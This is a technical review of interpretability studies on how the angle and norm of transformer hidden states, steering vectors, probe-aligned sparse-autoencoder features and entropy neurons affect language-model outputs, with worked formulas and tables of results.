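Vardhan and Teja also tried to locate the damage by saving the outputs of the attention blocks in an undisturbed run and inserting them into a disturbed one. At displacement 5, this removed 28.4% of the loss increase from rotation and 15.2% of the increase from rescaling. Inserting saved LayerNorm outputs at layers 8 to 15 removed 13.7% of the increase from rotation and 29.9% of the increase from rescaling. They conclude that direction acts substantially through attention and norm partly through LayerNorm. In Pythia-1.4B, inserting the saved attention outputs removed 23.8% of the increase from rotation and 2.0% of the increase from rescaling.

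The LayerNorm result needs a different interpretation because LayerNorm's output contains almost no information about the norm of its input. Restoring that output can help a rescaled run only if the direction of the state has changed since the rescaling. The 29.9% therefore measures damage that rescaling did by changing later angles, as in the example of the state (20, 0).

The percentages also cannot be read as shares of the damage along two separate routes, because the two repairs overlap. Restoring a layer's LayerNorm outputs gives its attention and feedforward blocks their original inputs, which restores the attention outputs too. For rotation, however, restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered only half as much as restoring attention alone. Unless attention was restored in more layers, restoring the feedforward outputs must have cancelled some of the benefit.

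### Other architectures

The pattern held only partly outside the Pythia family. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling at displacement 2. But repairing attention helped more after rescaling (34.4%) than after rotation (27.0%), the opposite of the result in Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation.

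Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation causes the reversal. But RMSNorm removes a state's norm just as LayerNorm does, so its formula doesn't explain the reversal. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in its training data and other parts of its design. The use of absolute displacements may matter too. A displacement of 2 is about a tenth of the norm of a typical state in Pythia-410M, but if TinyLlama's states are much shorter, shrinking them by 2 could reduce them to zero or reverse their direction. Making displacements proportional to each state's norm would distinguish this explanation from an effect of RMSNorm.

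### Equal lengths and opposite effects

Random rotations show the average damage from turning a state, but most of them barely move it along any particular decision direction. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study changes that do affect a decision. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways intended to keep the correct answer the same, and investigated why only some rewrites made Qwen3-32B fail.

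A rewrite changes the state of the last token by some vector $\delta_a$ at one layer and by $\delta_b$ at a later one. Hu and colleagues split the later difference into a part along the earlier one and a part r perpendicular to it:

$$\delta_b=(1+q)\,\delta_a+r .$$

The length of $\delta_b$ depends on q and the length of r, but not on the direction of r. The effect on the margin does depend on that direction, because to first order it is the dot product of $\delta_b$ with the gradient g. For example, if $\delta_a$ = (3, 0), q = 0 and g = (0, 1), then r = (0, 4) raises the margin by 4 and r = (0, −4) lowers it by 4, although $\delta_b$ has length 5 in both cases.

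One experiment tested this in the model by moving the state at layer 54 of 64 halfway back to its value for the original question, using 72 rewrites that had caused failures. The margin of the correct answer rose by 2.153 on average, and 51.4% of the answers became correct. Moving the state the same distance in random directions raised the margin by 0.013 and corrected 2.8%. Random directions are a weak baseline, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to every direction that affects the answer.

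A stricter experiment changed only the direction of r, keeping q, $\delta_a$ and the length of r fixed. The new direction came from another rewrite of the same question with the opposite outcome. The controls used random directions with matching rotation angles and state norms. Among 44 failed rewrites, 75% became correct after the swap, compared with about 39% after a random replacement. Among successful rewrites of the same questions, the swap caused 34% to fail, compared with about 1% for random replacements. Since the lengths were equal, the direction must account for the difference. Random replacements corrected about 39% of the failed rewrites, so removing the harmful direction was often enough to restore the answer.

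In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues restored the outputs of single blocks to their values for the original question. This brought the state at layer 54 about 10% closer to its original value, but the average effect on the margin, adjusted for random controls, was 0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.061 to 0.103. Restoring the same outputs improved the margin on some rewrites of the question and worsened it on others, because some rewrites had already improved the margin.

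Adding the signed dot product with the gradient also improved the prediction of failures. For 601 rewrites of questions from a second dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.974, using only the original margin and the sizes of the state changes, to 1.000. However, only 14 of the rewrites failed. The method also needs the original question, the correct answer and the gradient, so it can only explain failures after they happen.

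The gradient is also reliable only near the output. At layer 54, its prediction of the effect of replacing the last token's state was off by 0.18 on average, while the average effect was 0.90. At layer 32, a similar calculation on the main set of questions predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.683, which is worse than the 0.869 achieved by the original margin alone.

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues studied hints in the prompt that the model's written reasoning did not mention. They expected that adding the perpendicular part of the hint's effect to the model's states would make the hinted answer more probable on average. It did not do so for mathematics and health questions, where the mean effect was −0.002, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.010. The sign of the dot product with the gradient still matched the sign of the effect for 73 of 82 questions, while always predicting a decrease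 would have been right for 55. They chose this measure after the original test had failed, so it needs confirmation on new data.

### Turning a state towards another answer

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) shifted angle and norm towards the values for a specific answer. In their main task, models had to name the month that comes a given number of months after another. They used 144 prompts and compared only the logits of the twelve months. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

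At each layer, the last token's states were averaged over all prompts with the same answer. Adding the difference between two of these averages to the last token's state changed the margin between the two answers mainly in the last third of the layers. Adding a similar difference to the state of the starting month's token changed the margin mainly in the first two thirds. This suggests that the models first compute the answer from the input tokens and then turn it into a prediction at the last token.

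Two interventions changed direction and norm separately. The angle-only intervention replaced the direction of a state with the average direction for another answer, then restored the state's original norm. At the last token, this still changed the margin in the late layers. The norm-only intervention kept the direction and rescaled the state to the average norm for the other answer. This had no systematic effect at any layer. Tasks with days of the week and hours of the clock showed the same pattern.

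Replacing the direction at the input tokens, however, had almost no effect at any layer, even where adding a difference had worked. Haim and McNamee conclude that angles control predictions only in the late layers. But the two interventions differ in more than the norm, because replacement discards everything that distinguishes the state from the average, while addition leaves the rest of the state in place. The failure of replacement therefore does not show that early layers ignore direction.

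Haim and McNamee suggest that the softmax explains the weak effect of the norm. If h is the final state and W the matrix of unembeddings, then

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\|h\|\;W\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right).$$

The direction of h sets the ratios between the logits, and its norm multiplies them all. Doubling the norm turns logits of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, so the ratio of the two probabilities rises from e ≈ 2.7 to e² ≈ 7.4. The norm thus works like an inverse temperature, since temperature divides all logits before the softmax. Raising the norm makes the model more confident but cannot change which answer is most probable.

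All three models have a final normalisation layer, which the formula leaves out. This layer cancels any rescaling of the last state. The inverse temperature is the norm of this layer's output, and that norm is nearly constant. Rescaling the state at an earlier layer changes its weight relative to what later layers add, so it could in principle change the answer as well as the confidence.

### Separating angle and norm in steering

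Steering usually adds a multiple of a feature direction to a state, which changes the state's angle and norm together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control the two separately. Let s be a feature direction of length 1, r the norm of the state, and v the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to s. They set the steered state to

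$$y=\beta r\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right),$$

where γ is the cosine between the new state and the feature direction, and β is the factor by which the norm changes. With β = 1, this is a pure rotation.

Addition can reach the same angle, but with a different norm. If a state of norm r starts perpendicular to s, adding αs gives a cosine of γ when α = rγ/√(1 − γ²), and the norm grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²). This factor is 1.05 for γ = 0.3 and 1.40 for γ = 0.7. Because α is proportional to r, the same steering coefficient produces different angles in states of different norm. With a coefficient of 10, a perpendicular state of norm 20 reaches a cosine of 0.45, but one of norm 100 reaches only 0.10.

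Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets: one on truthfulness, two on sentiment and one on toxicity. Before steering, they trained probes on raw states, on states rescaled to length 1 and on norms alone. Rescaling changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy was 81.6% on raw states, 81.1% on rescaled states and 53.8% on norms. Across all combinations, probes trained on norms alone were 45 to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing.

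Norms can't carry much information if they hardly vary. At three quarters of the models' depth, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was about 6 to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models. It was 53% in Gemma-2-9B, so the failure of the norm probes is more informative in that model than in the others. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation was 100 to 479% of the mean, largely because the first token of a prompt has an unusual norm in Llama and Qwen.

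The norm varies little at the last token, which also weakens Haim and McNamee's norm-only result. If states for different months have nearly the same norm, rescaling one to the average norm for another month barely changes it. Their experiments used two closely related models.

Aparin and Gaintseva used perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, to measure how much steering damaged the model's performance on ordinary text. The table gives the perplexity with steering divided by the perplexity without it, averaged over models and datasets.

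| Cosine with feature direction (γ) | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% reduced the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8, and this increase gave the lowest perplexity in every test at that strength. The scores for the steered concept varied by only 2.5 percentage points across the four norms. Even so, a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold has little practical use. At γ = 0.5, where perplexity rises less, the same increase in norm lowered the ratio from 7.98 to 6.21.

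Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that a longer state has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. The architecture suggests a more specific explanation. The next block normalises the state, so its norm can affect the output only by changing how much the state weighs relative to what later blocks add. If a state starts perpendicular to the steering direction, rotating it to γ = 0.7 without changing its norm shrinks the part outside that direction to 71% of its original length. Also multiplying the norm by 1.2 brings that part back to 86%, and addition leaves it at 100%. Both therefore preserve more of the original content's weight relative to later additions than rotation alone does.

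In line with this, when steering was strong, adding the steering vector until each token's state reached a chosen cosine gave lower perplexity than pure rotation. But when all tokens shared one fixed coefficient, restoring the original norms after the addition made little difference to perplexity. The benefit of a longer state therefore seems to depend on how the steering varies between tokens, which neither explanation yet accounts for.

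Perplexity also depends on properties of a steered state that its norm and its cosine with the feature direction don't capture. In a smaller test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and rotated only the rest of the state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23%.

### The norm of a state and the strength of a feature

The probe results support the claim that a state's direction encodes concepts, but they don't show that a feature's strength is irrelevant. Rescaling a whole state to length 1 preserves the proportions between its features, so a probe on rescaled states can still detect how strong a feature is relative to the rest.

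Multiplying a state by 1.2 also leaves the relative strengths of its features unchanged, because it multiplies all their coefficients by 1.2. The same is true of the rescalings in Vardhan and Teja and in Haim and McNamee, except in the extreme cases where the state vanishes or reverses. If these interventions have a weak effect, that is little evidence about what would happen if a single coefficient grew, since that would also change the angle of the whole state.

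In the steering experiments, raising γ at a fixed norm lengthens the state's component along the feature direction and shortens the rest, so the angle between the state and that direction depends on the feature's relative strength. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 at the same norm increased the average gain in the concept scores from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, while perplexity rose from 1.1 to 8 times its normal value. At γ = 0.7, the gain fell to 3.5 points. The feature direction was the same throughout, so these differences come from the feature's strength relative to the rest of the state.

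## Experiments that remove aligned features

Researchers can remove features from a state to test whether the features that align best with a probe or a decision also affect the output most.

### A truth probe split into features

In a September 2026 preprint, Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics, with a prompt that told it to answer incorrectly. They examined the state of the last prompt token at layer 20. They built their truth probe with a method from earlier work, which regresses the states on whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeps the direction for truth. Despite the instruction to lie, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

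If a sparse autoencoder gives the state h the feature directions $d_i$ and coefficients $f_i$, the reading of a probe with weights w splits into one term per feature:

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The first ranking orders the 16,384 features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$. Since w is the same for every feature, this is a ranking by absolute cosine if all feature directions have the same length. The second ranking uses the sensitivity of the True/False margin M to each coefficient, averaged over prompts:

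$$A_i=\mathrm{mean}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|=\mathrm{mean}\,|g\cdot d_i| ,$$

where g is the gradient of the margin, which serves as the decision direction at this layer.

The two top-100 lists overlapped by 12%, and lists of other sizes overlapped by about as much. The top-16 lists shared two features and the top-200 lists shared 22, compared with 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance. The rank correlation between the lists was 0.10.

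The researchers left out a second probe, a logistic regression, because the features most aligned with it depended on the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) used in training. Its training accuracy was at least 98% with weak or strong regularisation, but the most strongly regularised version shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unregularised one.

### What removing the features changed

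Tiwari and colleagues compared the effects of removing three groups of features: shared features, which ranked near the top of both lists; probe-only features, which ranked high only for the probe; and random features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing probe-only features changed the probe's reading by 24%, while removing shared ones changed it by only 5%.

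The difference in flips persisted across five resamples of the data. It was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing 28 probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

They also trained a mask that selects features by how much each adds to the probe's reading, which depends on the feature's coefficient as well as its alignment. The next table compares sets of 16 features, with results averaged over five runs.

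| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the margin | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues describe the shift in the probe's reading as opposite to the change in behaviour. That is true of the shared and probe-aligned features, but the learned mask had the largest effect on both the probe's reading and behaviour.

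### Missing coefficients and wrong directions

Probe-aligned features may have a weak effect because the probe itself points away from the decision direction, so their weak effect alone doesn't show that a feature can align with a decision and contribute little to it. Suppose the probe is (1, 0) and the gradient of the margin is (0, 1). A feature along (1, 0) with a coefficient of 10 adds 10 to the probe's reading but nothing to the margin, because it is orthogonal to the gradient. A feature along (0.6, 0.8) aligns well with the gradient but adds only 0.08 to the margin if its coefficient is 0.1.

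Both kinds of error seem to occur in the experiment. The mask and the alignment ranking use the same probe but share only 3 of their 16 features, and the mask flips almost three times as many answers (17.6% against 6.1%). Removing the entire probe direction from the state flips 18.1%, so the mask's 16 features account for nearly all of that effect. The two sets flip similar numbers of answers per unit of shift in the probe's reading. The gap between them therefore comes mainly from how much of the reading each set supplies, which the alignment ranking cannot measure without coefficients.

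This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the coefficient. The alignment ranking ignores signs, so it can select features whose contributions cancel. Training the mask to reproduce the probe's reading discourages such selections. Ranking features by the average of their coefficient times their alignment would isolate the effect better.

Removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the probe-aligned features, even though it took away less of the state's norm (5.7% compared with 13.9%). The vector removed with the shared features must therefore have pointed in a direction that mattered more for the decision.

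The sensitivity ranking is a closer test of alignment with a decision. Its top 16 features had the largest dot products with the gradient, but removing them flipped only 5.4% of the answers. A feature with a large dot product may be nearly absent from most prompts, and the ranking was almost uncorrelated with the features' average coefficients (r = 0.07). The ranking also does not account for the gradient's sign, so it may mix features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False".

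Neither ranking includes the coefficient, so neither measures contribution. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that shared features do better because they are both active and aligned, but ranking high on both lists doesn't show that a feature is active, since neither list takes activity into account. It is still unclear why the overlap works better than either list.

When the researchers removed more of the shared features, the effect depended on the sign of each feature's contribution to the margin. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. Over the same removals, the average margin fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then rose to 1.87. The last 30 features had been lowering the margin, so removing them cancelled most of the earlier effect.

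### What the flips show about truth

In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the features are causal, but the raw counts exaggerate the imbalance because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. About 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones.

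The proposed explanation is that shared features carry the truth signal that the probe reads. But the probe's reading changed by only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The features might instead push the answer towards "True" for every statement.

The accuracy figures give some evidence against a push that affects all answers equally. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so 74 of the 90 flips must have made a correct answer wrong, and at least 70 of the flips to "False" were on true statements. The features may be stronger on true statements, or the instruction to lie may already have brought the answers to those statements close to flipping. Separate margins and coefficients for true and false statements would help distinguish these explanations.

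The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. In an additional test with a probe that detects cheating in computer code, the autoencoder's reconstruction of Qwen3-8B's states preserved only 26% of the probe's reading. Removing aligned features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed states but almost none on the original ones. Removing an autoencoder's features reveals little about a probe's signal if the autoencoder doesn't capture that signal.

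### Information that survives removal

Removing the whole truth direction left about 82% of the answers unchanged. Those answers may still have depended on truth, because the same information may be present along other directions.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). A probe may read y from the first entry alone. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second. Since the state still contains y in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

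Jiang tested this with small models that track the parity of a string of bits, the nesting depth of brackets or the result of successive permutations. After removing a probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the remaining state. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, removing one direction lowered a model's accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

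A stricter method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by a relative 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The method may not remove information that a model stores nonlinearly.

Removing a direction can also have little effect because the states have only small projections along it. For a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the larger set of directions destroyed almost all of it. The states' projections along the probe's direction were no larger than along a random one, because Jiang had trained the probe on rescaled entries and converting its weights back gave more weight to entries that barely vary.

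### A direction that steers but is hardly needed

Adding a feature direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even if removing that direction barely affects the behaviour that occurs naturally. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* for a valence direction, which separates good outcomes from bad ones.

Qwen3-4B moved through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried it to a square worth 15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps in advance. The valence direction was the difference between the mean states after good and bad outcomes, rescaled to length 1.

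A bad announcement moved the state by about −3.4 along this direction. Adding the same displacement in runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of actions (95% interval 2.4 to 5.4%), while displacements along eight random directions at right angles to it changed at most 1% each. But removing the direction in runs with announcements only reduced the difference between the actions that followed good and bad news from 0.313 to 0.303.

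The contribution formula explains how both results can hold. Suppose the announcement changes the state by cz + r, where z is the valence direction and r is perpendicular to it. To first order, the margin between two actions changes by

$$g\cdot(cz+r)=c\,(g\cdot z)+g\cdot r .$$

Steering along z adds only the first term, while removing z leaves only the second. For example, let z = (1, 0), g = (0.2, 0.5) and the announcement's effect on the state be (−3.4, −6). The announcement lowers the margin by 3.68. Steering by −3.4 along z lowers it by 0.68, and the announcement still lowers it by 3 after z is removed. Steering by six times as much lowers it by 4.08, more than the announcement does.

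Bad announcements changed about 41% of the actions before the wind, more than ten times as many as steering along this direction by the same displacement. Steering six times as hard changed about 50%. Most of the announcements' effect must therefore have come through other directions or other tokens, so removing this direction would probably leave most of it intact.

Removal changed 8.2% of individual actions, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction. This is compatible with the small change in the difference between good and bad news, because removal also deletes any projection that the two kinds of run share. Deleting that shared projection can change actions in both without bringing them closer together.

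Later blocks may also restore the removed information. Li and colleagues changed only the token where the model chose its action, so attention could still retrieve the announcement from earlier tokens. Removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the difference by 2%, with an interval that included zero.

The direction may matter more in other models. In Gemma-3-4B, removing only the part of the projection that depended on the announcement reduced the difference from about 0.51 to 0.45. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, removal at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training. Part of this increase arose because the difference before removal was smaller in the trained model (0.113 instead of 0.239), but the absolute reduction also grew, from 0.004 to 0.022. This comparison is based on only one training run.

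### Directions that detect and directions that intervene

A direction that separates two groups of states may not be the one that changes the output most. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared ways of finding directions on 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each example had a correct next word and an alternative, such as "she" and "he". They measured detection by how well a direction identified the concept, and intervention by how much moving a state along that direction changed the target's probability.

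One method, the contrastive mean, averages the differences between the states at the two words. Another averages differences between gradients instead. For each word, it takes the gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of that word. If F is the correct word and A the alternative, the difference between the two gradients is

$$\nabla(-\log p_F)-\nabla(-\log p_A)=-\nabla(\mathrm{logit}_F-\mathrm{logit}_A),$$

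because the softmax denominator cancels. Apart from the sign, the average is therefore the average gradient of the margin. The comparison is between a direction that describes how states differ and an average decision direction.

The averaged states were best at detection, but the averaged gradients had about twice as much effect on the output. Drechsel and Herbold chose the strength of each push on separate data and required the model to keep at least 99% of its score on ordinary text. The gradients' advantage over the states largely disappeared when they pushed all layers at once instead of one selected layer.

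The gap was clearer with logistic probes. On a task with the United States, China and Russia as answers, a probe in Qwen-3.5-2B had a perfect detection score, but pushing along its weights changed the target's probability by only 0.3 percentage points. Averaged gradients scored 82 out of 100 on detection and changed the probability by 17.4 points. In Mistral-7B, however, the probe changed it by 43.0 points and the gradients by 33.3, so a direction that detects the target well can also have a large effect on its probability.

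The position used to select features may explain part of the difference. The two words produce different states only after one of them appears in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model chooses the word. Gradients can be computed at that earlier position. When Drechsel and Herbold selected sparse autoencoder features there, the average effect rose from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still far below that of the gradient methods.

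They also trained small networks to learn a direction from the same signals and measured its cosine similarity with the corresponding contrastive mean. Higher cosine similarity generally went with better detection. It also went with stronger intervention when the direction was learned from states or from gradients with respect to the model's weights, but it had almost no relationship with intervention strength when the direction was learned from gradients with respect to states.

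This last result is surprising, because the contrastive mean of those gradients is an average decision direction. It may be because the comparison pools different models and tasks, and some outputs are much harder to change than others. A direction can align closely with the mean on a task where moving the activations in any direction has little effect on the output. The decision direction also varies between prompts, so a direction close to the average may not be close to the decision direction for a given prompt.

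### Long neurons with little direct effect

A component can also affect the output without noticeably promoting any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how entropy neurons do this. These neurons, which earlier researchers had found in the last feedforward block, have unusually long output vectors, but the vectors have little direct effect on the differences between logits.

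To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine between each neuron's output vector v and every token's unembedding, and then took the variance across tokens:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v)=\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot v}{\|u_t\|\,\|v\|}\right).$$

If the unembeddings have similar lengths, a low variance means the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax almost unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, and the unembeddings have almost no length along those dimensions.

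The neurons act through the final normalisation layer, whose divisor grows with the state's norm. Suppose the state has norm 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to the state and to every unembedding vector. The norm rises to 14.1, which shrinks a logit margin of 4 between the top two answers to 2.8. The top answer goes from 55 times as probable as the second to 17 times as probable.

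Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value. They measured the change in loss once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it.

These neurons affect the model's confidence but usually not its answer, unlike component B in the worked example, which decided the answer despite its low cosine. In Llama 2 7B, removing such neurons changed the spread of the probabilities but rarely the top prediction. An experiment that counts only flipped answers, as the truth-probe study does, could therefore miss their effect.

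One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small helps keep the model from being overconfident. Researchers gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%. The neuron had therefore been making the model less certain. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and reduced large losses when it was confidently wrong.

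Later work supports the view that entropy neurons act through normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant in GPT-2 models and briefly trained the models to adapt. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they work by changing the divisor. On text filtered to match the training data, the loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1, so the models performed almost as well without this mechanism.

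The same study measured the error from treating the divisor as fixed in direct logit attribution. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect on the correct token's logit (95% interval, 30% to 66%). In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to margins, because part of the change in one token's logit may be common to all tokens and cancel when the logits are subtracted.

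*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy neurons as a way to calibrate the output probabilities, which it separates from the question of how a model forms the confidence it states in words. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The paper infers that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between the two models. However, neurons with similar weights could still have different activations after post-training. With the same output vectors, higher activations would lengthen the state more and lower the model's confidence.

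## Whether cosine predicts the effect of steering

When steering pushes a state by a small length c (the dose) along a direction v of length 1, the gradient g of the margin gives the approximate effect:

$$\Delta M\approx c\,(g\cdot v)=c\,\|g\|\cos(v,g).$$

For a push of fixed length, on one prompt and at one layer, the effect is proportional to the cosine between the direction and the gradient. The gradient's length varies across layers and models, so a push with a higher cosine can have a smaller effect. For example, a push of length 5 with a cosine of 0.1 raises the margin by 0.5 if the gradient has length 1. With a cosine of 0.8 and a gradient of length 0.02, the same length of push raises it by 0.08.

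Steering studies often measure a cosine that isn't in this formula, such as the cosine between two steering vectors or between a steering vector and the examples that produced it.

### Agreement among training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely the training examples for a steering vector align with it. They used 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which matched some behaviour. For each question, they subtracted Llama-2-7B-Chat's state at the non-matching answer from its state at the matching one. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector, then computed the cosine between that vector and each difference.

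Adding the vector at layer 13 raised the margin of the matching answer on average, but lowered it on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In datasets where the training differences had higher cosines with the vector, steering had larger effects and lowered the margin less often. Braun (2025) reports the same pattern in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, and concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

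These experiments did not hold the dose fixed. Braun and colleagues mostly added the average difference at its original length, which depends on how well the examples agree. If every difference $d_i$ has length r and their average is $\bar d$, then the average cosine is

$$\mathrm{mean}_i\,\frac{d_i\cdot\bar d}{r\,\|\bar d\|}=\frac{\|\bar d\|}{r}.$$

An average cosine of 0.8 therefore gives a steering vector of length 0.8r, and an average of 0.2 gives one of length 0.2r. Longer vectors may explain part of the correlation between cosine and effect size. They are less likely to explain the difference in reliability, because lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect as long as the response is linear.

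The cosine between two steering vectors was less informative about their effect. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same examples using seven prompt formats. The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the formats performed about equally well. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values, because resampling 200 to 500 examples in one format gave vectors with cosines above 0.99.

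Two vectors can have the same effect but a low cosine with each other if they share the small component that produces the effect and differ in the rest. If both have a cosine of c with the gradient and their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, their cosine with each other is c². For example, if c is 0.26, their cosine with each other is about 0.07.

### Equal changes in the output distribution

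Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, controlled for steering strength. They built a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user claims, and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 960 other directions, scaling each one until it changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

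Pushes of equal length would not have been comparable, because the output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small push, the KL divergence is about ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the state. Fixing the divergence at κ determines c, and the change in a behaviour score s becomes

$$\Delta s\approx\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v\cdot\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}} .$$

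The ordinary length of v cancels. What remains is a measure of alignment with the gradient, in a geometry that F defines.

The 960 directions came from three families of 320. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine between each direction and the tested steering vector, and correlated it with the direction's effect on the margin:

- **Random signs.** These directions were averages of the same training differences as the tested vector, but with the sign of each difference chosen at random. The rank correlation was 0.94.
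- **Main directions of variation.** These were random combinations of the eight directions along which states varied most. The correlation was 0.84.
- **Random directions.** The correlation was 0.16, but the cosines had a standard deviation of just 0.014.

The last correlation is little evidence against cosine as a predictor. The tested vector's effect was 4.23, so a difference of 0.014 in cosine should change the effect by only about 0.06. Other differences between random directions mattered far more. The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, and one in twenty had an effect above 2.35.

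The effect of steering doesn't look proportional to cosine at first. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the tested vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of 0.69 had 91%. Luo and colleagues conclude that a vector can beat random directions without being uniquely good at producing the behaviour.

Much of this flattening comes from a part of the effect that doesn't reverse when the direction does. In a linear model, the effects of random directions would average about zero, because every direction is as likely as its opposite, but here they averaged 1.12. Taking half the difference between the effects at opposite cosines removes this part.

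| Size of cosine | Effect, positive cosine | Effect, negative cosine | Half the difference | Relative to cosine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 15% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 53% |
| 0.89 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 93% |
| 1 | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 100% |

The part of the effect that reverses is almost exactly proportional to the cosine, as the dose argument predicts. The rest may arise because any disturbance of the state makes the user's claim influence the answer less.

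This is the best evidence that cosine predicts the effect of steering, but the analysis covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues added it after their planned tests. Cosine with the tested vector also predicted the effect only because that vector had a large effect itself.

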